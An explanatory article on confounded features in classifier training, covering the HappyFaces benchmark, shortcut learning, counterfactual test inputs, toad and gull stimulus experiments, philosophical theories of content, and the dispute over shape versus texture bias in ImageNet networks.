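# Synthetic counterfactual inputs for separating confounded features

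## Features that always occur together and inputs built to separate them

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs or sentences, into categories. To make one, engineers usually collect examples, label each with its category, and train a neural network by adjusting it until its outputs match the labels. The labels specify the correct output for each example, but not which property of the input the network should use to produce it. If two properties occur together in every example, a network that uses one gives the same outputs as a network that uses the other, so comparing the outputs with the labels can't show which property a network has learned. One remedy is to make new inputs that have one property without the other, and to test or train the network on those.

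HappyFaces, an image dataset from the Oxford company Aligned AI, deliberately confounds facial expression with text. Each image is a face with a word written on it. In the labelled part of the dataset, the word is "HAPPY" on every smiling face and "SAD" on every unsmiling face. Training on these images could produce either an emotion classifier, which uses the expression, or a text classifier, which uses the word. Both would score 100% on the labelled images, but they would disagree on a smiling face with the word "SAD". In its announcement, *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*, Aligned AI guessed that a typical network would use the word because it is more prominent than the expression.

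| | Word: "HAPPY" | Word: "SAD" |
|---|---|---|
| **Smiling face** | Diagonal: labelled "happy" | Off-diagonal: no labelled images |
| **Unsmiling face** | Off-diagonal: no labelled images | Diagonal: labelled "sad" |

Expression and word agree in the two diagonal cells, which contain all the labelled images, and disagree in the off-diagonal cells. The terms "diagonal" and "off-diagonal" come from *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021), which uses larger grids. In one of its examples, shape, colour and size each take three values and always vary together in training, so any one of them predicts the label perfectly. A small blue triangle is an off-diagonal input because its size matches category 1, its shape category 2 and its colour category 3. The network's answer indicates which of these features it used.

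Scimeca and colleagues also defined a score for this. A network's score for a feature is its average accuracy over all cells of the grid when each cell is labeled by that feature alone. A network that follows one feature perfectly scores 1 for that feature and 1/L for any other, where L is the number of values each feature can take. For HappyFaces L is 2, so a network that classifies only by the text scores 100% on words and 50% on expressions, although its accuracy on the diagonal is 100% for both.

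### Confounding and shortcuts

The expression and the word are candidate features: properties of the input that could each explain the training labels. Candidate features that occur together in the data are confounded. They are perfectly confounded if they never come apart there, and partially confounded if the off-diagonal cells are thin but not empty. (Statisticians use "confounder" more narrowly, for a common cause of two variables.)

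Partial confounding is more familiar. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, most of the blond people are women with long hair, and *DDB* (2025) uses this example to show how gender can act as a proxy for hair colour. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) built a dataset similar to HappyFaces but only partially confounded. They put a watermark on CelebA faces, making it bolder on most of the smiling ones and fainter on most of the others. Their classifier learned to use the watermark and sometimes ignored the mouth.

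*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions. In its toy example, a network has to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. At least three rules fit these pictures: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. A person would use shape, but a simple fully connected network learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance once the shapes were moved.

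Features can be confounded in the data without a given classifier learning a shortcut from them. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for auditing text classifiers, treats confounding and shortcut learning as separate questions because a model may exploit only some of the attributes that correlate with the label. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026), classifiers learned shortcuts from four of the five spurious correlations planted in sound recordings.

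When several features are equally predictive, networks favour some over others. Scimeca and colleagues trained three kinds of network on simple drawn shapes with equally predictive features, and all three relied on colour far more than on any other feature. Two of them relied on colour alone, leaving the other features at the 33.3% that the formula predicts. They argue that networks tend to learn features with short descriptions. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) supports this in theory for a two-layer network on an artificial problem, showing that a simple spurious feature competes with the more complex true one during training and eventually suppresses it. So when the intended feature is harder to compute, as a facial expression probably is compared with a coloured bar, it is safer to assume that the network has learned something else.

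### Why more data from the same source does not help

When features are only partly confounded, collecting more data can resolve the ambiguity. If one photograph in a thousand breaks the usual pairing, a million photographs contain about a thousand exceptions, and an engineer can find those and give them extra weight. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) does this on Waterbirds, where waterbirds mostly appear over water and landbirds mostly over land. Its method identifies the exceptions without labels marking them, then retrains with more weight on them. Accuracy on the combination of bird and background with the worst results rises from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true combinations are known.

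With perfect confounding, the share of off-diagonal inputs is zero, so a larger sample contains none either. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) generalise this in *Diversify and Disambiguate* by considering the set of all classifiers whose expected error on a data source is at most a small number ε. If error is the share of wrong answers, any two classifiers in this set disagree on at most 2ε of the inputs, since at least one must be wrong wherever they differ. The emotion classifier and the text classifier both have zero error on the HappyFaces source, so they never disagree on it. Extra training images cannot favour one over the other, and neither can a held-out test set, the standard safeguard, because its images come from the same source.

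Held-out data can also mislead under partial confounding. Delzer and Bender deliberately kept the correlation in their validation images, as it would be in practice, and found too few exceptions to choose between models reliably. More data alone does not solve the problem when the bias is systematic. Geirhos and colleagues observed that even very large real-world datasets usually contain many shortcut opportunities.

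Examining how the classifier reaches its answers can partly solve the problem without new inputs. Lee and colleagues suggest heatmaps, which mark the regions of an image that mattered most to the output. These would probably work for HappyFaces if the word and the mouth occupy different pixels, and they did reveal the watermark to Delzer and Bender. But as Delzer and Bender note, heatmaps are hard to read when the features overlap in the image, as a background texture and a colour cast do. For example, a heatmap that highlights a tank does not show whether the classifier used the tank's outline or its brightness.

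### Finding the missing examples

Confounded features can be separated with an input that combines them in a way the original data never does. Such inputs sometimes occur without anyone building them, as in the best-known story about confounded features, which almost certainly never happened. In the story, the US military trained a network to spot camouflaged tanks. The network sorted the held-out photographs perfectly but failed on a new batch, because all the tank pictures had been taken on days with one kind of weather and all the pictures of empty forest on days with another. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay on gwern.net, collects decades of retellings that disagree about whose tanks they were and what the network detected instead. It traces the story to its probable origin, a speculative question that Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s.

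*Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, by Leask, Armstrong and Gorman of Aligned AI, describes an experiment in which a classifier meant to detect tanks learned to detect brightness. They gathered photographs of tanks on bright days and of forests on dark days, and fine-tuned a CLIP vision transformer, an image network already trained on captioned pictures, to separate the two. It separated a sample of 30 training photographs perfectly. They then gave it similar photographs in which brightness and tanks went together less closely. When they ranked 30 of these by the classifier's confidence that a tank was present, the two groups were no longer cleanly divided, and many of the pictures towards the "tank" end had no tank in them.

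Next they trained a second classifier that also fitted the original labels but used a different feature, and searched the new photographs for those on which the two classifiers disagreed most. These were in effect the off-diagonal cells, bright forests and dark tanks, and the two most extreme pictures were enough for a person to see what each classifier was doing. The evidence is thin, since the post shows ranked pictures but gives no accuracy figures, and a commenter who asked for technical details was told that a paper was forthcoming. They also interpreted the difference as brightness, though the photographs must have differed in other ways, such as place and camera.

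That paper appears to be *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025), which describes the method in detail. The method trains several classifiers that all fit the labelled data and pushes them to disagree confidently on the unlabelled inputs where they already disagree most. It needs a pool of unlabelled inputs that includes some on which the candidate features disagree. The share of such inputs in the pool is the mix rate, and the task gets harder as it falls. HappyFaces was built to measure performance on this task. Contestants get labelled images, plus unlabelled images covering all four combinations of the two features, and must produce a classifier for each feature. Aligned AI's early method averaged 92.5% at a mix rate of 10%, compared with 75% for a system that produces the text classifier twice. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues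 acknowledge that the classifiers may find some irrelevant feature to disagree about.

When the mix rate is zero, the data contains no examples that separate the features. Researchers can find or take photographs of dark tanks, but for a rare disease that doctors always treat in the same way, or a style of writing that only one group uses, examples of the missing combination may be scarce, expensive or nonexistent.

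### Constructing them

A constructed input is one that somebody makes by editing, rewriting, rendering or generating, rather than one found in the world. The off-diagonal HappyFaces images are constructed simply, by writing "SAD" on a smiling face, for example. Most features are harder to separate, and researchers have several techniques for doing so.

- Human edits: a person changes an example by hand, for instance by rewriting a film review so that praise becomes criticism while the plot summary stays as it was.
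- Model rewrites: a language model does the same job on instruction, at far lower cost and with less certainty about what else it changed.
- Image editing: software alters one part or attribute of a photograph, by pasting a bird onto a new background or by steering a generative network until a face stops smiling.
- Style transfer: an algorithm repaints one picture with the surface texture of another, which is how a cat can end up with the skin of an elephant.
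- Rendering: a graphics program draws the scene from a list of settings, so that every combination is available by construction. The drawn shapes of Scimeca and colleagues came from such a list, with nearly three million combinations of colour, shape, size, angle and position.
- Sampling from a generator: a model that has learned to produce images or text makes new ones from scratch. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (2023) took its inputs from a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture step by step.

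These tests can also use audio. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes experiments that slightly equalise a recording, or crop an irrelevant stretch of it, and check whether a music classifier's output changes when it should not.

Nearly all of these techniques require somebody to name the features first, which the search for disagreement does not. A tester who has never thought of brightness will not darken the tanks. When Scimeca and colleagues trained networks on faces in which age, gender and ethnicity all predicted the label, none of the three was enough to account for the networks' perfect scores on the diagonal, and the researchers suspected a further cue that nobody had labelled. The same issue came up when a commenter on HappyFaces asked what would stop contestants from cropping each image into a face half and a word half. The reply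 was that this would be cheating, since it would use the contestant's own knowledge of what the features are. Another commenter pointed out that this knowledge is an asset for an engineer with a product to ship.

### Probing and training

Constructed inputs can be used to probe a trained classifier or to train one. In probing, the tester shows the classifier off-diagonal inputs and records its outputs without changing it. In training, the engineer adds such inputs, with labels, to the data, which changes what the classifier learns. The same picture can serve either use, but only training requires a label. If the classifier outputs "sad" for the smiling face marked "SAD", that is evidence that it reads the word, though the strength of the evidence depends on details of the input and the test. To label that picture for training, the engineer has to decide whether the classifier should identify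 the expression or the word.

No experiment on the classifier can determine which feature it should use. According to Aligned AI's announcement, an answer of "sad" is a mistake if the customer wanted an emotion classifier, and an answer of "happy" is a mistake if the customer wanted software that extracts text from images. Geirhos and colleagues say that the intended solution to their stars and moons example is "in the eye of the beholder". In the 2024 survey's example, someone who wants to sort pictures of birds by the birds' features should regard the background as spurious, while someone who wants to sort the same pictures by habitat should regard the bird as spurious.

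The missing information has to come from a person or a written specification, but little of it may be needed. Lee and colleagues imagine a training set of cows on grass and camels on sand, and two classifiers that fit it, one that uses the animal and one that uses the ground. One labelled photograph of a cow in the desert is enough to choose between them. In their experiments with perfectly confounded features, using four labels from the new setting to choose between existing classifiers worked better than using 128 labels to retrain an ordinary one.

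## What a response to a constructed input shows about the concept in use

Suppose a tester takes a smiling HappyFaces image, changes its word from "HAPPY" to "SAD", and sees the classifier's answer change from "happy" to "sad". The tester will probably conclude that the classifier uses the word. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. The constructed input differs from an input in the original data only in feature A.
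2. The classifier's output changed.
3. So the classifier uses A.

The original image and its edited copy form a counterfactual pair, meaning two inputs meant to differ in only one feature. Most edits also make off-target changes to other properties. "SAD" is shorter than "HAPPY", so it has less ink and covers less of the face, and either difference could have changed the answer. The pair only has to match in the other properties that affect this classifier, but the tester rarely knows what those are. The meaningless string "DSA" can serve as a control edit. If it changes the answer as often as "SAD" does, the classifier is probably responding to the letters or the length rather than the word.

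If a classifier gives different outputs for a photo of a face and an edited copy, some difference between the two images must have caused the change, because a trained network with fixed weights normally gives the same output for the same input. But one pair is little evidence about how the classifier behaves in general. The face may have been a borderline case where almost any edit would have changed the output, so testers use many pairs and report an average.

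The conclusion that a classifier "uses A" is also weak, since it means only that A affects the output for some inputs, and other features may matter too. An unchanged output doesn't show that the classifier ignores A, because a classifier can use a feature and still give the same answer after a particular edit to it. The argument also assumes that the classifier handles the edited image in the same way as the originals, which is doubtful if the edited image is unlike anything in the training data.

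### Four rules for HappyFaces

HappyFaces is simple enough that we can list every rule that uses only the expression and the word. The training labels fix the answers in the two diagonal cells. A rule can give either answer in each of the two off-diagonal cells, so 2 × 2 = 4 rules fit the labels perfectly.

| Rule | Smile, "SAD" | No smile, "HAPPY" |
|---|---|---|
| Smile: "happy" if the face smiles | happy | sad |
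| Text: "happy" if the word is "HAPPY" | sad | happy |
| And: "happy" if both are true | sad | sad |
| Or: "happy" if at least one is true | happy | happy |

Each rule gives a different pair of answers, so the tester can identify a classifier's rule from its answers in both cells, but not from one answer alone. The tester who changed the word on a smiling face and got "sad" can exclude the smile rule and the "or" rule, but not the "and" rule, which uses the expression as well as the word. If the answer had stayed "happy", the tester might have concluded that the classifier ignores the word, which would be wrong if it followed the "or" rule. Changing the word on an unsmiling face would have exposed the error.

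The number of rules that fit the labels grows quickly with the number of features. With k two-valued features there are 2^k cells, and the labels fix only the two diagonal ones, so 2^(2^k − 2) rules fit. This is 64 rules for three features and 16,384 for four.

Real networks also don't fit the table neatly. If a classifier answers "sad" to 70 of 100 smiling faces marked "SAD", it isn't following any of the four rules exactly. Something else about the images, perhaps the size of the lettering or the width of the smile, must determine which ones get that answer.

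Even clean answers in both off-diagonal cells don't fully identify the concept the classifier uses. Suppose every smiling face in the dataset shows its teeth and no unsmiling face does. A rule that looks for visible teeth then gives the same answers as the smile rule in all four cells. To separate the two rules, the tester needs closed-mouth smiles and toothy grimaces, which are the off-diagonal cells of a new grid. If the classifier follows the teeth, it might still be responding to any bright patch in the lower half of the face.

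Another difficulty is that a rule based on whether the face and the word disagree can give the same answers as the smile rule or the "and" rule. The rule "read the word, but reverse it if the face disagrees" gives "happy" for a smiling face marked "SAD" and "sad" for an unsmiling face marked "HAPPY". These are the smile rule's answers, even though this rule starts with the word. The rule "answer 'sad' if the face and the word disagree, and otherwise go with the face" matches the "and" rule in every cell. A smiling face with no word on it separates these last two rules. The "and" rule gives "sad" because "HAPPY" is missing, while the mismatch rule gives "happy" because there is no word to disagree with the face.

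### Preference, reliance and sensitivity

When people say that a classifier uses the word more than the expression, they may mean preference, reliance or sensitivity. Preference is which of two features the classifier follows when they conflict. Testers measure it with cue-conflict inputs, each of which has features that point to different labels, such as the smiling face marked "SAD". The well-known shape and texture scores for image networks measure preference. Reliance is how much the classifier's accuracy falls when testers suppress a feature, for instance by blurring out the word. Sensitivity is how strongly the output responds to a feature, regardless of how the classifier uses other features.

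An invented example shows how they can disagree. Let E be +1 for a smile and −1 for no smile. Let W be +1 for "HAPPY", −1 for "SAD" and 0 for a word too smudged to read. The classifier computes the score E + 2W and answers "happy" if the score is positive, "sad" if negative, and guesses if it is zero. In the test images, which are ordinary, the face and word agree, except that 40% of the words are too smudged to read.

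| | Word | Expression |
|---|---|---|
| Preference: share of legible conflicts in which the classifier follows the feature | 100% | 0% |
| Reliance: fall in accuracy without the feature | 0 points | 20 points |
| Sensitivity: change in score when the feature is reversed | 4 | 2 |

When the word and the expression conflict, the classifier always follows the word, because the word has twice the weight. But blurring all the words doesn't lower its accuracy, since the expression alone always gives the right answer. With the expressions hidden, the classifier has to guess on the 40% of images with smudged words, and it gets half of those wrong. So it follows the word when the two conflict, but relies on the expression for its accuracy. If every word were legible, its reliance on each feature would be zero, because it could use the other when one was hidden.

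Preference can also hide how similar the two features' influence is. A classifier with the score 10E + 11W follows the word in every conflict, as the first classifier does, but it is nearly as sensitive to the expression. A slightly fainter word or a slightly broader smile could reverse its answer. An engineer should measure reliance to learn what will happen when the words disappear, and preference if he or she expects misleading words.

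### Moving stripes and the toad's idea of prey

Biologists used this experimental design on animals long before anyone used it on neural networks. The common toad hunts beetles, woodlice, worms and millipedes, which mostly move along their long axis. Being edible is therefore confounded with being elongated in the direction of motion in the toad's surroundings. From the early 1960s, Jörg-Peter Ewert and his colleagues used artificial prey to separate the toad's visual cues. Ewert summarises this work in *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads*.

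Researchers moved black shapes in a circle around a toad, at constant speed against a white background, and counted how often it turned towards them. They lengthened the shape along its direction of motion in one series, across that direction in another, and in both dimensions together in a third. The toad treated extra length along the direction of motion as a sign of prey, within limits, and extra length across it as a sign that the shape was inedible or threatening.

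The most informative comparison used a single stripe, which the laboratory called a "worm" when it moved lengthways and an "antiworm" when it moved broadside on. Because the stripe was the same in both cases, its size, area and colour couldn't explain why the toads hunted one and not the other. Its orientation still could have, since a worm moving sideways is horizontal and an antiworm moving sideways is vertical. To check this, the researchers changed the direction of travel. The toads treated a horizontal stripe moving vertically as an antiworm, so they were responding to the relation between the stripe's shape and its motion.

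The toads' rule depended on conditions too. With white stripes on a black background, the toads discriminated less strongly and snapped at the trailing end of the stripe instead of the leading end, so they usually missed. Toads were also harder to provoke into hunting during the mating season. Any statement of what a toad treats as prey needs to specify such conditions, and a statement about a classifier probably does too.

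Ewert's group also recorded from a type of neuron called T5.2 in freely moving toads. These neurons fired strongly just before a toad turned towards a wormlike stripe, but produced only one or two impulses for the antiworm. The researchers then destroyed the pretectal thalamus, a region that inhibits these neurons, and the toads stopped distinguishing worms from antiworms. Counting responses shows which properties matter, while recordings and lesions can show how the animal computes them, and so can distinguish between procedures that produce the same responses.

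A natural input can also have one of the confounded features without the other. The red earthworm *Eisenia foetida* has the right shape but is distasteful to toads, and it still triggers T5.2 firing and prey capture, according to *Seeing Past Causes* (Collier, 2018), a thesis on what such neurons represent.

### Model heads that beat the real thing

Young herring gulls peck at the red patch on a parent's yellow bill, and the parent responds by regurgitating food. Niko Tinbergen and his students tested what triggers the pecking by showing chicks model heads with different colours, bill shapes and head shapes. Most of these were small edits to a realistic head, but the model that Tinbergen and Albert Perdeck found most effective was a long, thin red rod with three white rings near the tip. According to the Peninsula Clarion's *Why seagulls have a red dot on their bill*, the rod drew 26% more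 pecks than a realistic plaster head.

Biologists call this a supernormal stimulus. It is strong evidence that chicks don't respond to an object according to how closely it resembles a parent, because then no object could get a stronger response than an accurate copy. Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, describes earlier experiments in which the responses to separate features added up to the response to a complete model. In an additive system, like the score E + 2W, an object that exaggerates the right features can score higher than any natural one. Ross-Smith also describes a learned version called peak shift. An animal trained to respond to one stimulus and not to another often responds most to a third, which is past the rewarded stimulus in the direction away from the unrewarded one. A classifier trained to separate two categories could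 easily do the same, so the input it most confidently labels "happy" need not look much like a happy face.

Chicks' pecking at the rod is better evidence of what they respond to than of why they respond. Tinbergen and Perdeck suggested that a chick crouching in the nest sees the bill from below, which makes the red area look longer. Ross-Smith tested this on lesser black-backed gulls and found little support for it. Chicks of several species without the red patch also show supernormal pecking. She found some evidence that the rod appeals to feeding preferences, since chicks chose food that was red, thin or striped. But she couldn't exclude the possibility that the response is an accidental by-product of the chicks' nervous systems.

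Researchers usually have to narrow down the relevant feature in rounds. In *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks*, Hailman first found that the bill was the main part of the stimulus that makes laughing gull chicks peck. He then made a second series of models that differed only in the bill, which was pointed, rounded, short, or very long and thin.

The gull experiments also show how a response can change for reasons unrelated to the edited feature. In Tinbergen's original data on patch colour, chicks pecked more at a black patch than at a red one. He later attributed this to having shown the red model more often than the others, and he adjusted the figures. In *Tinbergen revisited*, ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) ran the test both ways. When they showed the red model more often, the chicks lost interest in it disproportionately, and it came first only when they showed all the models equally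 often. Ross-Smith met a related problem when her chicks pecked about twice as fast at one plain control model in a session where most of the other models were highly attractive.

A network with fixed weights doesn't change between images as a chick does when it gets bored or excited, so these errors don't carry over. Another of Ross-Smith's results is relevant, though. She altered the ultraviolet reflectance of the red patch on real gull heads, and on the first day chicks seemed to peck more at both the enhanced and the reduced versions. This suggests they were responding to novelty and not to ultraviolet light, much as a classifier might respond to the mismatch between a face and a word. The effect was absent on the second day, and because she had only three heads, she suspected it might have come from those particular heads. Testing a change in both directions, and on many examples, guards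 against mistaking a response to novelty or to particular examples for a response to the feature.

### Whether a concept is a disposition

The concept a classifier uses can be understood as a disposition, a tendency to respond in certain ways to certain inputs, whether or not those inputs ever occur. Glass is fragile even if nobody drops it, and a trained network's output for a smiling face marked "SAD" is likewise settled before anyone makes the picture. This view fits the practice of testing well, because each constructed input reveals a little more of the disposition.

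Whether a network's response to a constructed input is a mistake depends on something outside the network. Suppose two customers buy the same network, and it answers "sad" to a smiling face marked "SAD". The answer is a mistake for the customer who wanted an emotion classifier and correct for the one who wanted a text classifier. This is a problem for the view that a concept is just whatever triggers the response, because on that view nothing that triggers the response can be an error.

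Philosophers of mind have debated a natural version of this problem for decades. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things and gets fed because enough of them are flies. Philosophers disagree about whether the signal in its brain represents a fly, food, or a small dark moving thing. Many hold a teleological theory, on which a signal's content depends on its function, meaning what natural selection favoured it for. This theory allows for error because a thing can fail to perform its function. As Collier explains, an atrophied heart still has the function of pumping blood even if it can't pump.

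The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes an objection by Jerry Fodor. Suppose, unrealistically, that in the frog's surroundings all flies are small, dark, moving things and all small, dark, moving things are flies. Snapping at flies is then as useful as snapping at small, dark, moving things, so nothing in the frog's history favours one description of the function over the other. The two features are perfectly confounded, and natural selection has the role that labels have in training a model.

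Karen Neander argues that the frog represents something small, dark and moving. Its visual system isn't causally sensitive to whether an object is nutritious or is a fly, and selection can't have favoured a sensitivity that no frog had. Ruth Millikan looks instead at the part of the frog that uses the signal. The prey-catching system does its job of feeding the frog only when the signal coincides with food, so on her theory the signal means "frog food".

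Testing a frog with an input that never occurs in the wild, such as a small dark pellet moving past it, can't show whether Neander's or Millikan's account of the frog's signal is right. The frog will presumably snap at the pellet, as both accounts predict. The signal is correct on Neander's account, because the pellet is small, dark and moving, but false on Millikan's, because the pellet isn't food. The test can refute the claim that the frog's eye responds only to flies, which neither Neander nor Millikan makes.

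Paul Pietroski thought behaviour should count for more in determining what a state represents. He imagined creatures called kimu that acquire, by mutation, a brain state triggered by red. They enjoy the state, so each morning they climb a hill to see something red, and this happens to keep them away from predators called snorf. Millikan's theory implies that the state represents a lack of snorf. Pietroski objected that the kimu would eagerly walk over to a red flag planted among the snorf, and that they may never have seen a snorf. Millikan accepted that on her theory the state means "fewer snorf this way". She distinguishes the property that a state represents from the property that causes it, so the red flag case doesn't refute her theory.

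No finite set of tests can exclude every alternative that philosophers could raise. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* discusses a dragonfly whose neurons might represent mosquitoes, or might represent things that are either mosquitoes or flying pigs. The two hypotheses differ only on flying pigs. A tester can build a model flying pig and use it to exclude the second hypothesis, but could always invent another. Artiga regards this as a general problem in philosophy, not one specific to theories of content. Classifiers have the same problem, and in practice testers have to decide which alternatives are plausible enough to check.

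Several philosophers accept more than one answer. Collier argues that the toad's T5.2 neurons represent both a wormlike shape and prey, because the shape explains how the visual system works and the prey explains why snapping is appropriate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Bergman's view that the frog's signal is harmlessly indeterminate, rather like a vague word. Millikan (2021), in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, accepts some indeterminacy but thinks it is local, and that most contents are determinate within fairly narrow limits. Buckner, in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, opposes fixing content by evolutionary or learning history. His objection has some force for classifiers, since a history of perfectly confounded data gives no basis for choosing either feature.

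Collier's position seems the most useful for classifiers. A tester who says a classifier detects the word is describing what it is causally sensitive to, as Neander does for the frog, and constructed inputs are good evidence for that. An engineer who calls the same program an emotion detector, because other software uses its answers to find happy customers, is describing what its users need it to track, as Millikan does. Both descriptions can be true, and if they are, the program is an emotion detector that works badly.

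### Features that cannot be varied separately

All these tests require changing one feature while leaving the other alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes the idea of causation behind them, roughly that if C causes E, then changing C in the right way should change E. In James Woodward's influential 2003 version, X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a chosen set of variables, if some possible intervention on X would change Y while all the other variables in the set stay fixed.

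That definition works properly only if the variables are independently fixable, meaning that each can be set to any of its values whatever values the others have. Expression and word meet this requirement because all four combinations are possible, even though two never occur in the labelled data.

When one feature entails another but not the reverse, a tester can't vary them fully independently but can still test which one a classifier responds to. For example, any image with the word "SAD" on it has a three-letter word on it, so a tester can't change the word's length and keep it as "SAD". The tester can, however, replace "SAD" with "JOY", which also has three letters. A classifier that outputs "sad" only for the word "SAD" will output "happy" for "JOY", while one that outputs "sad" for any three-letter word will still output "sad".

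Features are harder to separate when one consists of others. A smile in a photograph is a pattern of pixels, so nobody can remove the smile and keep every pixel the same, but it does not follow that the smile has no effect on the classifier. Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, argues that philosophical arguments of this form are mistaken about what should be held fixed. A fairer test uses many different pixel patterns that are smiles and many that are not. If the classifier's answer stays the same within each group and changes between them, "smile" is a good description of what it responds to. Philosophers still disagree about how interventions work in such cases. Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024), in *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience*, construct what they consider the strongest version of the opposing argument, then propose a way to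 overcome it.

If two features entail each other, both off-diagonal cells are impossible and no input can separate them. For example, a word spells S-A-D from left to right exactly when it spells D-A-S from right to left, so a classifier that reads perfectly in one direction and one that reads perfectly in the other will agree on every possible image. If concepts are dispositions, the two classifiers use the same concept. Telling them apart would require examining how they work inside, as Ewert's group did with electrodes in the toad.

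## Images with conflicting cues and the dispute over shape and texture

Shape and texture go together in almost every photograph of an object. A photograph of a cat shows both its outline and its fur, so a network that recognises cats could be using either. Many researchers assumed that networks use shape, combining edges into parts such as wheels, and parts into whole objects such as cars. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this with pictures that have the shape of one object and the texture of another. The networks mostly classified the pictures by texture, while people classified them by shape.

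This finding became one of the most influential about image networks, and it is now one of the most disputed. It concerned convolutional neural networks (CNNs) trained on ImageNet, a very large collection of photographs in 1,000 labelled categories. CNNs apply the same small filters at every position in an image and combine the results over many layers.

### The 2018 experiment

Earlier evidence had suggested that CNNs rely on texture. They could still classify pictures whose overall shape was scrambled, and they did badly on sketches. BagNets are a type of CNN that uses only small patches of an image. Even with patches of 9 by 9 pixels, a BagNet's top five predictions included the right label for 70% of ImageNet photographs. So small patches contain enough information for a fairly good classifier, but this doesn't show that ordinary CNNs use nothing else.

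Geirhos and colleagues first tried removing texture by turning photographs into black silhouettes and line drawings. CNNs did much worse on these than people did. But CNNs tend to do badly on any picture that looks very different from their training data, so the low scores didn't prove that the missing texture was the cause. The researchers wanted pictures that looked more like photographs and contained both shape and texture cues.

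The experiment started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, car, clock and elephant, and 48 pictures of textures, three per category. The elephant textures were close-ups of skin. Many manufactured objects have no distinctive surface, so the texture for bottles, for example, was a picture of many bottles side by side. The experiment used only source pictures that all four of its CNNs classified correctly, since a network that can't recognise a texture by itself could hardly follow it when it conflicts with shape.

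The researchers combined the pictures using style transfer, which uses a trained network to describe each picture differently. The description of the object records which visual features the network detects and where they are, while the description of the texture records which features tend to occur together, regardless of location. An algorithm then gradually adjusts the pixels of a new image until it roughly matches both descriptions.

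The researchers made five images for each of the 256 (16 × 16) pairings of a shape category with a texture category, or 1,280 in total. In 80 of these, the two categories match, as when a bicycle shape has a bicycle texture. The researchers excluded those from the analysis, which left 1,200 cue-conflict images.

Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions said there was no right or wrong answer. The CNNs classified the same images, and the researchers converted their 1,000 possible labels to the same 16 categories. They then calculated a score for each person and network:

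shape bias = n_shape / (n_shape + n_texture)

Here n_shape is the number of answers that matched the image's shape, and n_texture is the number that matched its texture. Answers that matched neither don't count. People scored 95.9%. Among the CNNs, AlexNet scored 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. ResNet-50's top guess for the best-known image, the cat with an elephant's skin, was "Indian elephant".

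The researchers also told ten other people to ignore the shapes and click on the texture's category. These people still showed a substantial shape bias, so the bias doesn't seem to depend on how people interpreted a vague instruction.

To find out why the networks preferred texture, Geirhos and colleagues used style transfer to replace the texture of every ImageNet photograph with that of a randomly chosen painting. A ResNet-50 trained on the resulting images had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for the same network trained on the original photographs. They concluded that the preference came from the training data, not the network's design.

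### Objections to the images

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the transferred textures also carry colour and pieces of outline. A boat with a "chair" texture is covered in bits of chair, so a network that answers "chair" may have recognised a chair's leg. Geirhos and colleagues had partly accepted this. They defined texture as a pattern whose statistics are the same everywhere in the image, and noted that such a pattern can contain small shapes, like the individual bottles in a crowd of bottles.

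Style transfer also applies the texture to the background. In an image of an aeroplane with a clock texture, the aeroplane's outline is in one place but the clock pattern is everywhere. CNNs add up local evidence from across the image, so they receive more evidence for "clock" than for "aeroplane". Burgert and colleagues argue that this pushes CNNs towards the texture whether or not they have a general preference for it.

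In one of their original control experiments, Geirhos and colleagues cut textures to fit the silhouettes of other objects and left the background white. The CNNs showed less texture bias on these images, as we would expect if the background had inflated the original scores. However, the researchers found the images much harder to interpret because the line between shape and texture was less clear.

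Burgert and colleagues also object to the icons that people clicked on, which were silhouettes and might have encouraged people to match shapes when they were unsure. This could have exaggerated the difference between people and networks, but it can't have affected the networks' scores.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, add that style transfer does not ensure that the two cues are equally strong. For example, when a keyboard is given an elephant's skin, the keyboard practically disappears. They also tested whether style transfer keeps the cues separate. If it preserved shape properly, the categories that networks recognise best by shape in the stylised images should also be the ones they recognise best from silhouettes and outlines. The results correlated with those for outlines but not silhouettes, which suggests that some of the overall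 shape was lost. Texture recognition also correlated with these measures of shape, although recognition of a pure texture should be unrelated to them.

The shape bias formula can mislead because it doesn't show how often a network recognises either cue. In an example from Kim and colleagues, one network correctly identifies the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2%, while another scores 80% and 20%. Both have a shape bias of 0.8, although the second recognises each cue ten times as often. A network's shape bias can also rise only because the network has become worse at recognising textures.

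Restricting the labels causes a similar problem. Suppose a network ranks "rabbit" first and "cat" second for an image. If "rabbit" isn't an allowed label, the network's answer counts as "cat". When Kim and colleagues allowed every label, CNNs named the shape in an average of 4% of the images and the texture in 21%, so about three-quarters of their answers matched neither cue. With restricted labels, the figures were 20% and 30%.

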